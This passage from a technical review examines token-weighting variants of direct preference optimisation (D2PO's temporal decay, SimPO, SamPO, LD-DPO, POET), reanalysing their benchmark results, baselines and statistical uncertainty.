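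With off-policy data, D2PO's lead in length-controlled win rate was smaller, at 2.8 points for Llama, 2.2 for Gemma and 5.2 for Mistral-NeMo. Its leads on Arena-Hard, in the same order, were 9.3, 7.7 and 3.3 points. Ordinary DPO hardly improved the models on these data (Llama's length-controlled win rate went from 40.1% to 40.3%), so it was easy to beat.

Shao and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor error bars. If each comparison is a simple win or loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2's 805 instructions and about 2.2 points on Arena-Hard's 500 questions. Differences between training runs add to this error. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a controlled study of 20 DPO variants, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters five times per variant and tested it on school mathematics. Plain DPO's accuracy had a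 standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. A variant called ORPO averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, but even that difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of variants tested. D2PO's larger leads are probably real, but a lead of one or two points from single runs is weak evidence of an improvement.

### The choice of γ

In the on-policy runs, every γ below 1 beat DPO with β = 0.1 on length-controlled win rate, and γ = 0.98 gave the highest win rate for all three models. The table gives these win rates in per cent.

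| Model | γ = 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 (DPO) | 1.01 | 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.5 | 50.5 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 47.6 | 38.3 | 39.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.0 | 59.3 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 53.4 | 48.1 | collapsed |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | 57.9 | 58.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 53.3 | 48.1 | collapsed |

Each model also had its best Arena-Hard score at 0.98. But Shao and colleagues chose this value using the benchmarks on which they report results, which favours a value that happened to do well. Mistral-NeMo's win rate is more than three points higher at 0.98 than at either neighbouring value, a peak so narrow that some of it may be chance.

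In the off-policy runs, γ = 0.95, not 0.98, gave every model its highest Arena-Hard score and raw win rate, but also its longest answers. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 made Gemma's AlpacaEval 2 answers about 18% longer and raised its raw win rate from 42.1% to 48.1%, while its length-controlled win rate stayed at 50.1%. The steeper decay thus helped mainly by making answers longer. In their main off-policy table, Shao and colleagues use γ = 0.97 for Llama and Mistral-NeMo and 0.98 for Gemma.

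### A lower β closes much of the gap

The paper's appendix includes a second DPO baseline for the on-policy data, with β = 0.01 instead of 0.1. Shao and colleagues write there that DPO performs better with this value, but their main table includes only the weaker baseline. The next table gives D2PO's lead over each baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Baseline | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Arena-Hard |
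|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO, β = 0.1 | +5.9 | +1.2 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO, β = 0.01 | +3.6 | −0.9 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO, β = 0.1 | +6.3 | +10.2 | +9.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO, β = 0.01 | +2.7 | +2.7 | +1.2 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | DPO, β = 0.1 | +8.8 | +3.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral-NeMo 12B | DPO, β = 0.01 | +4.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 |

Lowering β accounts for 8.5 of the 9.7 points by which D2PO leads on Arena-Hard with Gemma. When Shao and colleagues corrected Gemma's Arena-Hard scores for style, D2PO scored 67.2% and DPO with β = 0.01 scored 66.4%. They also trained the larger Gemma 2 27B, on which D2PO led the better DPO baseline by 1.5 points in length-controlled win rate and 1.2 points on Arena-Hard. SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability, had the highest length-controlled win rate for that model, 61.3% against D2PO's 60.5%.

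D2PO's most consistent advantage over the better baseline is in length-controlled win rate. For Llama and Mistral-NeMo, its answers were 12% and 14% shorter than those of DPO with β = 0.01, while its raw win rate was only slightly lower. The cap on total weight may explain this result.

Shao and colleagues found some direct support for this explanation. They took 1,000 random pairs and compared the loss with the difference in length between the two responses. Under DPO, the loss was larger for pairs whose preferred response was longer, so these pairs had more influence on training and pushed the model towards long answers. D2PO reduced this imbalance, but it didn't always make answers shorter. Gemma's answers after on-policy D2PO were as long as after DPO with β = 0.01, and 12% longer than after DPO with β = 0.1.

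Shao and colleagues did not run a full search over β for either method. They list a range of 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO, but their result tables contain only those two values, and they always set β = 0.1 for D2PO. For the off-policy data, the appendix gives a single DPO row, so the effect of a lower β there is unknown. Other papers report much higher scores for plain DPO. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on similar on-policy data and reports AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 66.9% and 70.4% for DPO, depending on whether the score corrects for length. Xiao and colleagues, who used β = 0.01 and DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, report a rise in length-controlled win rate from 52.6% to 78.4% for the same starting model. Scores from different training set-ups and judges aren't directly comparable, but these show that plain DPO can improve Gemma far more than Shao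 and colleagues' weaker baseline suggests.

### How much the decay lowers β by itself

A fall in total weight has some of the same effect as a lower β. With γ = 0.98, the weights of a 300-token response add up to about 50 instead of 300. DPO with equal weights would have the same product of β and total weight if β were about 0.017:

$$0.1 \times \frac{50}{300} \approx 0.017.$$

This figure is the author's own calculation, not Shao and colleagues'. It is only a rough equivalent, because log-ratios differ in size along a response. If the largest log-ratios come early, the weighting shrinks the sum by less than five sixths, and the matching β is higher.

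By default, the decay starts at the prompt, which lowers the weights further. A prompt of 100 tokens multiplies them by $0.98^{100}$, or 0.13, so the matching β for a 300-token response falls from 0.017 to 0.0022. Even the baseline with β = 0.01 matches D2PO's total weight only when the prompt has about 25 tokens. For longer prompts, D2PO constrains the model less than either DPO baseline does.

Shao and colleagues also tried starting the decay at the first response token. This version still beat DPO but did much worse than the default. Both versions have the same relative weights within a response, since the second token always counts 0.98 times as much as the first. They differ only in a factor that depends on the prompt and multiplies the whole pair. Unless the difference in results is due to chance, it must come from this factor rather than from greater emphasis on early tokens. Shao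 and colleagues conclude that a proper scaling factor is very important.

That factor also changes which pairs influence training the most. At the first step, a pair with a 200-token prompt has a gradient only $0.98^{180}$, or about 2.6%, as large as that of an otherwise identical pair with a 20-token prompt. By default, D2PO therefore learns mainly from pairs with short prompts. This could help if long prompts come with less reliable labels or less typical tasks, but the effect has nothing to do with the order of tokens in a response. Training DPO with equal token weights and the factor $\gamma^l$ in front of each pair, where $l$ is the prompt length, would test this, but Shao and colleagues list no such run.

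A cleaner test of position would hold the total weight fixed. Huang and colleagues do this with their attention-based weights, scaling them to sum to the number of tokens in the response, as in ordinary DPO. With the same scaling, a 300-token response under γ = 0.98 would have a weight of about 6 on its first token and 0.1 on its 200th. Any remaining gain over a well-tuned DPO baseline would be much better evidence that early tokens should get more weight.

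### Late emphasis and other shapes of decay

Setting γ above 1 raises the total weight as well as favouring later tokens, so the poor results there don't prove that early tokens are crucial, as Shao and colleagues claim they do. The extra weight acts like a much higher β. For a 300-token response with β = 0.1, the equivalent β with equal weights is about 0.63 at γ = 1.01 and 6.3 at γ = 1.02, and a prompt increases it further. With β effectively this large, small changes to the model are enough to satisfy the loss, and training soon stops making progress.

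The scores fit this explanation. After on-policy training with γ = 1.01, Gemma had a length-controlled win rate of 48.1% and an Arena-Hard score of 43.7%, compared with 47.2% and 44.1% before any preference training. Llama and Mistral-NeMo also ended up close to their starting scores. The models seem to have learned very little, rather than learned the wrong thing from late tokens. The collapses at γ = 1.02 aren't surprising either, since the weight at position 1,000 is then about 400 million and the training responses could have up to 2,048 tokens. A fair test of late emphasis would use weights that increase with position but have the same total as DPO's.

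Shao and colleagues also compared the exponential decay with three other shapes, using Gemma 2 9B and on-policy data. "Head" gives full weight to the first share γ of the response and none to the rest. "Linear" lowers the weight in a straight line to zero at that point. "Power law" uses $1/t^\gamma$, which falls steeply over the first few tokens, then more slowly than an exponential. (The printed formula starts at $t=0$, where this weight is infinite, so the count must start at 1.) The table adds the two DPO baselines. Its last column is again the author's calculation, for a response of 300 tokens with no weight lost to the prompt. It assumes a γ between 0.5 and 1 for the three other shapes, since the paper's comparison doesn't list their values.

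| Weights | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | β × total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, β = 0.1 (DPO) | 53.4 | 56.7 | 30 |
| Head | 54.7 | 57.4 | 15–30 |
| Linear | 54.5 | 59.4 | 7.5–15 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.98 (D2PO) | 59.7 | 66.4 | 5 |
| Equal, β = 0.01 (DPO) | 57.1 | 65.2 | 3 |
| Power law | 57.7 | 71.2 | 0.6–3.3 |

Arena-Hard scores follow the last column closely. Methods with a large total weight score between 56% and 60%, and those with a small total weight score above 65%, whether or not they favour early tokens. The head and linear shapes favour the start of the response but gain only one to three points over DPO with the same β. Shao and colleagues write that these two shapes do worse than ordinary DPO, which is true only compared with the β = 0.01 baseline.

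The power law has the best Arena-Hard score in the table by almost five points. Shao and colleagues still prefer the exponential decay, because the power law did not control length well. Its Arena-Hard answers were 14% longer than D2PO's, and the plain Arena-Hard score rewards length. They report no style-corrected score for the power law, so it isn't clear whether the exponential shape is the better choice. The exponential's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is two points higher, though.

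### Training without the reference model

D2PO also works without the reference model. The weighted sum then contains only the trained model's own log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big)\Big].$$

Shao and colleagues justify this version for on-policy data. The reference model tends to give similar probabilities to two responses it generated itself, so subtracting its log-probabilities changes the margin less. In their measurements, the difference between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses was closer to zero on average, and varied less, with on-policy pairs than with UltraFeedback's original pairs.

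Without a reference model, D2PO's results were close to those with one. Length-controlled win rates were 53.9% for Llama, 60.8% for Gemma and 62.4% for Mistral-NeMo, all slightly higher than with ordinary D2PO. The reference-free version beat SimPO, which also uses no reference model, by 2.4 to 7.4 points in length-controlled win rate and by 0.7 to 4.2 points on Arena-Hard. It also saves the memory and computation that a reference model needs.

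A decay makes particular sense without a reference model because it limits the effect of response length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers an unweighted sum, and a long response scores worse than a short one even if their tokens are equally likely. SimPO corrects this by dividing by the length. With γ = 0.98, a 400-token response and a 200-token response have almost the same total weight, so no division is necessary. However, the paper lists no run that omits both the reference model and the decay, so the effect of the decay in this setting is unmeasured.

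The appendix contains an error in its on-policy results. Six of the rows for Mistral-NeMo, including those for SimPO and for D2PO without a reference model, repeat Gemma's figures exactly. The main table has different figures for Mistral-NeMo, so this looks like a copying mistake. The comparison of β depends on the rows for DPO and ordinary D2PO, which aren't affected.

### Mathematics and human judges

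Shao and colleagues tested Llama and Gemma on several standard benchmarks to see whether the improvements in chat had weakened other abilities. The table shows per cent accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on MATH, which contains harder ones.

| Model | Benchmark | Before training | DPO | SimPO | D2PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 78.5 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 72.0 |
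| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 7.9 | 7.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | GSM8K | 87.4 | 88.5 | 88.2 | 88.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MATH | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 21.2 |

D2PO did better than DPO in all four rows, by at most two points. According to the abstract, D2PO improves performance without compromising general capabilities, but Llama lost 6.5 points on GSM8K and 3 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. D2PO preserved more than DPO did on some other tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama scored 61.7% before training, 56.7% after DPO and 61.4% after D2PO.

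These figures don't settle whether giving early tokens more weight works badly for mathematics, where the deciding mistake often comes late. The models were trained on UltraFeedback's general instructions, so the tests measured side effects on mathematics. To show whether a steep decay removes the signal from the deciding mistake, the experiments would have to train models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

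Four people also compared answers from the Gemma models trained with DPO and D2PO, shown in varying order so that position wouldn't reveal the method. Each person judged 50 pairs per benchmark for accuracy, completeness and relevance. On AlpacaEval 2, D2PO won 116 comparisons, tied 36 and lost 48. On Arena-Hard, it won 107, tied 62 and lost 31. Counting a tie as half a win, D2PO's win rate was 67% on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard (the paper's text swaps these two figures).

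With 200 comparisons per benchmark, results this far above 50% are very unlikely to be chance, and they don't depend on GPT-4's judgments. But Shao and colleagues don't say which β the DPO model had. If it was 0.1, as in the main comparison, the human judges were comparing D2PO with the weaker baseline, whose answers were also shorter. The evaluation is good evidence that the D2PO model was better than that particular DPO model, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from early weighting.

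### Tests by other researchers

Later papers on token weights often discuss D2PO without running it. Huang and colleagues leave it out of their comparison with twelve other methods. *GAW-PO* compares itself with three token-weighting methods, none of them D2PO. *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) also omits D2PO, but it tests DPO with random token weights, a useful control that Shao and colleagues lack. Random weights did worse than equal ones on most of its measures, so varying the weights is not enough to produce a gain. The repository for Shao and colleagues' code had one star and no copies by other users when its ecosyste.ms index page, *d2po*, was last updated. These counts are weak evidence of how much D2PO is used, since anyone with a working DPO program can add the weights in a few lines.

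Xiao and colleagues tested D2PO on a fine-tuned Mistral 7B that had not yet had preference training. They used UltraFeedback's original responses and the recommended γ of 0.98, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 results.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.9 | 10.6 | 1,569 |
| DPO with decay | 15.1 | 14.8 | 1,925 |
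| SimPO | 20.0 | 18.0 | 1,777 |
| SimPO with decay | 12.5 | 7.9 | 1,127 |

The decay raised DPO's length-controlled win rate by 2.2 points, at the low end of the 2.2 to 5.2 points that Shao and colleagues found with off-policy data. It also made answers 23% longer. Xiao and colleagues' DPO baseline used β = 0.01, and they list no separate β for the run with decay. If that run also used 0.01, its total weight was a tenth of that in Shao and colleagues' experiments, so this is not an exact replication.

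Adding the decay to SimPO made the results much worse, possibly because the two corrections for length work against each other. If every token has a log-probability of −1, SimPO's average is −1 for any response. But if the decay weights the tokens and SimPO still divides by the full length, a 100-token response scores −0.43 and a 400-token response −0.12, so the longer one has an advantage before training begins. Pairs in which the shorter response is preferred then have the larger loss and dominate training, which would fit the drop in answer length. Xiao and colleagues don't describe how they combined the two methods, so this explanation is a guess. The result doesn't contradict Shao and colleagues' success without a reference model, because their version doesn't divide by length and they tested it only on on-policy data.

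The same comparison includes SamPO, which randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number. SamPO doesn't favour early tokens, yet it raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 22.4%, more than four times the gain from temporal decay. On this model and these data, removing the difference in length helped much more than giving early tokens more weight.

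## Cutting responses to equal length

When all tokens have equal weight, a 400-token response contributes twice as many terms to DPO's margin as a 200-token one. Several methods correct for this by changing the token weights. The simplest, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET), cuts the longer response to the length of the shorter. Xiao and colleagues designed it to focus training on the opening of a response, but their experiments suggest that most of its gain comes from making the lengths equal.

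### How length enters the margin

Let $\bar\rho(y)$ be the average log-ratio of the tokens in a response. With equal weights, the margin is

$$M = |y_w|\,\bar\rho(y_w) - |y_l|\,\bar\rho(y_l).$$

Suppose the average log-ratio per token is −0.02 in both responses, which can happen because DPO often makes even preferred responses less probable. If the preferred response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, the margin is −4. With the lengths swapped, it is +4. For β = 0.1, the factor that sets the size of the update is 0.60 in the first case and 0.40 in the second. The pair with the longer preferred response therefore gets a 50% larger update, even though the average change per token is the same in both responses. With an average of +0.02, the pair with the longer rejected response would get the larger update.

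Two papers explain the problem less convincingly. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO overestimates the reward of long preferred responses, so pairs containing them contribute more to the gradient. But an inflated reward margin shrinks the factor that scales the pair's update. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) differentiate the loss with respect to the probability of each response. The derivative is larger for the less probable response, which is usually the longer one. But training adjusts the network's parameters, and the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the response's probability, which cancels the difference.

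The experiments are more persuasive. Lu and colleagues trained Tulu 2, a fine-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 49.7% before DPO. It rose to 51.0% after training on the set with longer preferred responses, but fell to 40.6% after training on the set with shorter ones. In the second case, accuracy on IFEval, the test of following instructions, fell from 37.2% to 6.0%. When they repeated the training on the set with shorter preferred responses, using an equal number of terms from each response, the average was 49.7% and the IFEval score was 33.9%. The data were the same, so the unequal number of terms must have caused most of the drop.

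In ordinary datasets the preferred response is usually the longer one, and models trained on them typically write long answers. Liu and colleagues found that DPO lengthened AlpacaEval 2 answers in all six of their settings, by 8% to 41%. Lu and colleagues found no such change in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose answers stayed at about 420 tokens.

### Four sets of weights

Let $k$ be the length of the shorter response in a pair. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, gives each token a weight of $1/|y|$, so a response scores the average of its token terms. It also drops the reference model and requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed amount $m$:

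$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - m\Big)\Big].$$

The paper calls this amount γ, but it is unrelated to a discount factor. Each response's token weights sum to 1, so β has to be much larger than in DPO, typically 2 to 2.5. In a 300-token response, β = 2 multiplies each token's term by about 0.007, which is close to DPO with β = 0.01.

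SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, keeps the reference model. It gives a weight of 1 to all tokens of the shorter response and to $k$ tokens drawn at random from the longer one, and a weight of 0 to the rest.

LD-DPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, reduces the weight only beyond the shared length:

$$w_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } t<k,\\ \alpha & \text{if } t\ge k,\end{cases}\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

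Setting α = 1 gives DPO, and α = 0 gives POET's weights. POET removes the longer response's extra tokens from the data, so a developer can combine it with any direct alignment method without changing the loss. The table compares the weights for a pair of responses with 200 and 400 tokens.

| Method | Token weight | Total weight of the short response | Total weight of the long response | Share of the long response's weight on its first 200 tokens |
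|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| SimPO | 1 divided by the response's length | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| SamPO | 1 for 200 tokens per response, 0 for the rest | 200 | 200 | 50% on average |
| LD-DPO, α = 0.5 | 1 up to token 200, then 0.5 | 200 | 300 | 67% |
| POET | 1 up to token 200, then 0 | 200 | 200 | 100% |

Only LD-DPO and POET give more weight to early tokens, and they do so only in the longer response. If both responses have the same length, these two methods are identical to DPO, whereas an exponential decay would still give more weight to the opening tokens.

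If the two responses share an opening, its tokens still cancel out in the loss under DPO, LD-DPO and POET, but not under SimPO, which gives them twice as much weight in a 200-token response as in a 400-token one. SimPO's loss therefore depends partly on text that can't explain the preference.

### Gains from correcting for length

SimPO needs length normalisation because it has no reference model. For a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Meng and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% with SimPO, 11.9% with SimPO without length normalisation, and 15.1% with DPO. Without normalisation, the model produced long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without normalisation, 0.59 with DPO and 0.34 with full SimPO. DPO's correlation falls between the other two because subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities already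 offsets some of the effect of length. With normalisation but $m = 0$, SimPO's win rate was 16.8%, so the required margin between responses accounted for much of its advantage over DPO.

SimPO can also overcorrect. When Lu and colleagues tested it with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a dialogue dataset, its answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 113 for SamPO. One answer was "Sure!", where the preferred response offered to supply links.

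SamPO raised Tulu 2's length-controlled win rate from 15.0% with DPO to 17.6%, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's from 23.2% to 32.0%. Llama's answers became 11% shorter. SamPO benefits from a lower β. In shorter training runs with Llama, its length-controlled win rate was 33.1% with β = 0.01, 29.1% with 0.1 and 26.7% with 0.5. There is no matching series for DPO, so it is hard to tell how SamPO would compare with a well-tuned baseline.

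Lu and colleagues also tried replacing the random sample with an average. They divided each DPO sum by the length of its response and multiplied it by the average length of the two responses. Tulu 2 then reached only 14.5%. They think averaging loses the variation among tokens. But on average, SamPO gives tokens the same relative weights as this method does. In the pair with 200 and 400 tokens, both methods count a token in the long response half as much as one in the short response. The total weight of each response differs, at 200 for SamPO and 300 for the average. The gap in results must therefore come from this difference in total weight, from the randomness of the sample or from chance. Keeping the $k$ tokens with the largest log-ratios instead of random ones gave 14.3%.

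LD-DPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO in all six settings that Liu and colleagues tested, by 1.9 to 5.3 points, and its answers were 8% to 39% shorter. Reducing the weights only in long preferred responses raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate from 40.2% to 43.4%. Reducing them only in long rejected responses raised it to 42.2%, and doing both raised it to 44.0%.

The best α values for the three instruct models were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and those for the fine-tuned base models were 0.1 to 0.2 lower. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, performance fell again as α went from 0.5 towards 0, although the answers barely got shorter. Liu and colleagues conclude that the extra text contains information about preferences. They chose α by benchmark score, which makes LD-DPO look somewhat better than it is, but the result is still evidence against giving that text no weight.

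### The theorem behind POET

Xiao and colleagues justify POET with a preference model for prefixes. Imagine an annotator who sees only the first $k$ tokens of each response and takes into account how well each is likely to continue. In the notation of the token-level derivation of DPO, the score of a prefix is

$$G_k(y) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_k),$$

and the chance that the annotator prefers one prefix to the other is $\sigma\big(G_k(y_w) - G_k(y_l)\big)$. The value $V^*(s_k)$ accounts for what may follow the cut.

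In the proof, the intermediate values cancel as they do for whole responses, and the future value in $G_k$ cancels the one left over at the cut:

$$G_k(y) = V^*(s_0) + \beta\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\rho^*_t.$$

The first term is the same for both responses, so only the DPO loss on the two prefixes remains. Therefore, if the labels come from this annotator, training on prefixes has the same optimal policy as training on complete responses.

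The theorem allows training on responses cut to equal length but gives no reason to prefer it, because the proof doesn't require the two prefixes to have the same length. The future value makes up for whatever the cut removes, so cutting one response after 50 tokens and the other after 300 would keep the same optimum.

The labels are a bigger problem. Real annotators compare complete responses, and POET reuses their labels for the shortened pair. The total reward of the longer response is

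$$\sum_{t=0}^{|y|-1} r(s_t,a_t) = G_k(y) + \beta\sum_{t=k}^{|y|-1}\rho^*_t.$$

The last sum measures how much better or worse the ending turned out than expected at the cut. It affects the label but is missing from the shortened pair. Suppose the preferred response is the shorter one and scores 3, while the prefix of the rejected response scores 2.5. The annotator in the theorem would prefer the shorter response to this prefix with 62% probability. If the rejected response then ends with an error that lowers its score by 2 points, its total is 0.5 and the probability rises to 92%. POET would attribute the effect of this later error to the prefix. If the ending is instead unexpectedly good and adds 1 point, the response with the worse prefix is more likely to be preferred.

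Xiao and colleagues argue that the difference between the two future values becomes negligible for long prefixes, because the gap in prefix quality levels off in their experiment. But this levelling off shows only that the expected outcome has stopped changing. If the reward comes at the end of the response, as it does with the reward model they used, the difference between the future values is the quality gap, which was near its largest when it levelled off. POET depends on the two responses keeping their ranking after they are cut, which Xiao and colleagues tested separately.

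Researchers cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, had a model complete it, and used the reward model ArmoRM to compare the result with the originally shorter response. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% of UltraFeedback pairs, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of pairs in two datasets of Llama 3 8B Instruct's own responses. The 98.5% figure is partly due to the set-up, because ArmoRM had also labelled that dataset by picking the best and worst of five responses.

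### POET's results

The next table gives each model's scores without and with POET. The first four rows use UltraFeedback's original responses and the last two use responses from the model being trained.

| Model and method | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base, DPO | 12.9 → 24.7 | 10.6 → 17.7 | 11.2 → 14.6 | 1,569 → 1,401 |
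| Mistral 7B Base, SimPO | 20.0 → 24.2 | 18.0 → 23.7 | 16.0 → 17.4 | 1,777 → 1,939 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, DPO | 16.9 → 28.4 | 14.4 → 21.4 | 18.6 → 25.5 | 1,644 → 1,403 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, SimPO | 28.0 → 33.8 | 25.3 → 32.3 | 13.5 → 14.8 | 1,777 → 1,964 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO | 65.9 → 70.4 | 63.3 → 58.2 | 36.3 → 29.1 | 1,998 → 1,615 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, DPO | 78.4 → 79.7 | 76.1 → 72.2 | 61.2 → 61.7 | 2,026 → 1,756 |

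POET improved every score for the two base models, which had first undergone supervised fine-tuning. The gains with DPO exceeded 11 points of length-controlled win rate and are too large to be chance. For the instruct models, length-controlled win rates rose much less and raw win rates fell. Llama 3 8B Instruct also lost 7.2 points on Arena-Hard. Xiao and colleagues attribute the lower raw win rates to shorter answers, but a loss as large as the one on Arena-Hard may also mean that some answers left out useful content.

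UltraFeedback's responses come from many different models, so the two responses in a pair may differ more in length than if one model had written both. That would explain why POET helps most on UltraFeedback, but Xiao and colleagues don't report the length differences.

POET also lowered the score in one case. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO on three datasets and compared the change in length-controlled win rate with the share of rankings that survived the cut. POET lowered the win rate by 2.8 points when 93.8% of rankings survived, but raised it by 2.0 points at 98.5% and 2.9 points at 98.9%. They conclude that POET works best when the cut preserves the ranking and the two responses clearly differ in quality. This conclusion is reasonable, but the Mistral model doesn't fit the pattern. It had the lowest share of preserved rankings, 91.4%, and still gained 4.2 points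 with SimPO and 11.8 with DPO.

POET had its largest effect on safety. Xiao and colleagues trained the two base models on PKU-SafeRLHF, treating the safer response in each pair as the preferred one, then tested them on the harmful instructions in the AdvBench benchmark. The share of responses that the classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled safe rose from 45.2% with DPO to 82.1% with POET for Mistral, and from 78.3% to 87.3% for Llama. They attribute this to safe and unsafe responses diverging early. But they didn't run SamPO on the same data, so the improvement could also come from removing the effect of length. The test also doesn't show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests.

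### Equal length or early emphasis

POET both equalises the lengths and moves weight towards the start of the longer response. To separate the two effects, Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of shortening the data for Mistral. They either kept a fixed share of each response, or first cut both responses to the length of the shorter one and then kept a share of what remained. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

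| Share of tokens kept | DPO, original lengths | DPO, equal lengths | SimPO, original lengths | SimPO, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14.1 | 23.5 | 12.5 | 19.9 |
| 50% | 17.2 | 24.9 | 17.0 | 26.1 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 24.5 |
| 100% | 12.9 | 24.7 | 20.0 | 24.2 |

Keeping only the first half of each response raised DPO's win rate from 12.9% to 17.2%, while equalising the lengths raised it to 24.7%. Early emphasis doesn't fully explain the smaller gain. Halving responses of 400 and 200 tokens also halves the difference in their lengths, from 200 to 100 tokens, and halves the total weight, which acts like a lower β.

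Once the lengths were equal, cutting the responses further changed DPO's win rate by between −1.2 and +2.0 points. With win rates near 25%, the standard error from the benchmark's 805 questions is about 1.5 points, so these differences may be chance. Removing the late tokens caused little loss but brought no clear benefit.

SamPO's 22.4% on the same model supports this reading, because SamPO achieves about four fifths of POET's gain over DPO without any early emphasis. Early emphasis could account for at most the remaining 2.3 points.

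With SimPO, however, SamPO brought no improvement (19.6%, compared with 20.0% without it), presumably because SimPO already gives both responses the same total weight. POET still added 4.2 points. Early emphasis might explain this gain, but keeping only the first half of each response lowered SimPO's score by 3 points.

A more likely reason is that late tokens are easier to predict. Suppose each of the first 100 tokens has a log-probability of −1.5 and every later token has one of −0.5. A 200-token response then averages −1.0 and a 400-token response averages −0.75, so SimPO scores the longer one higher even if it is no better. A random sample of the longer response's tokens keeps this advantage because it includes the easy late tokens. Cutting both responses to their first 200 tokens removes the advantage, since both then average −1.0. If this is the reason, POET helps because it compares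 tokens at the same positions, whether or not the early ones matter more.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether POET improves openings. They cut responses from models trained with and without POET at various lengths, had the original fine-tuned model complete them, and scored the results with ArmoRM. The openings from POET models scored higher at every length, which shows that they improved, but a model that has become better for any other reason would also write better openings.

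### Training on the first part of each response

If most of the information about a preference comes early, a reward model should still learn well from shortened responses. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by keeping a fixed share of each response, so the ratio between the lengths of the two responses in a pair stayed the same. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model as a reward model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of pairs in which one response is known to be better. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for four training datasets.

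| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Half of each response was enough to match or nearly match the full data in every case. People wrote and compared the responses in SHP, so the result isn't limited to text from language models.

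However, the totals combine large changes in opposite directions. With each Skywork response cut to its first 40%, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.0% on reasoning pairs but fell from 80.7% to 70.4% on ordinary chat pairs. With each RLHFlow response cut to half its length, accuracy on reasoning rose from 59.8% to 83.7%, while accuracy in the other three categories either fell or barely improved. The openings of responses would be an odd explanation for such a large rise, since errors in reasoning often come late. Truncation also makes responses closer in length, which could stop a reward model from relying on length, but Qi and colleagues didn't test this.

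They found a similar pattern with DPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 21.5% before training and 24.9% after training on full Skywork responses. Training on only the first half of each response gave 25.2%, the first third 23.5% and the first quarter 21.1%. This doesn't fit well with a steep decay. With γ = 0.98, the first quarter of a 300-token response has 78% of the total weight, yet training on the first quarter alone produced no gain that the benchmark could detect. On Xiao and colleagues' data, by contrast, a quarter of the equalised responses preserved nearly all of POET's gain.

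Training on the first half of each response is enough, but the second half might have worked just as well, since a well-written response is usually good throughout. Training on second halves, or on random halves, would show whether the opening is more useful than the rest. SamPO comes close to such a test for the longer response in each pair, and its results give little reason to think the opening is more useful.

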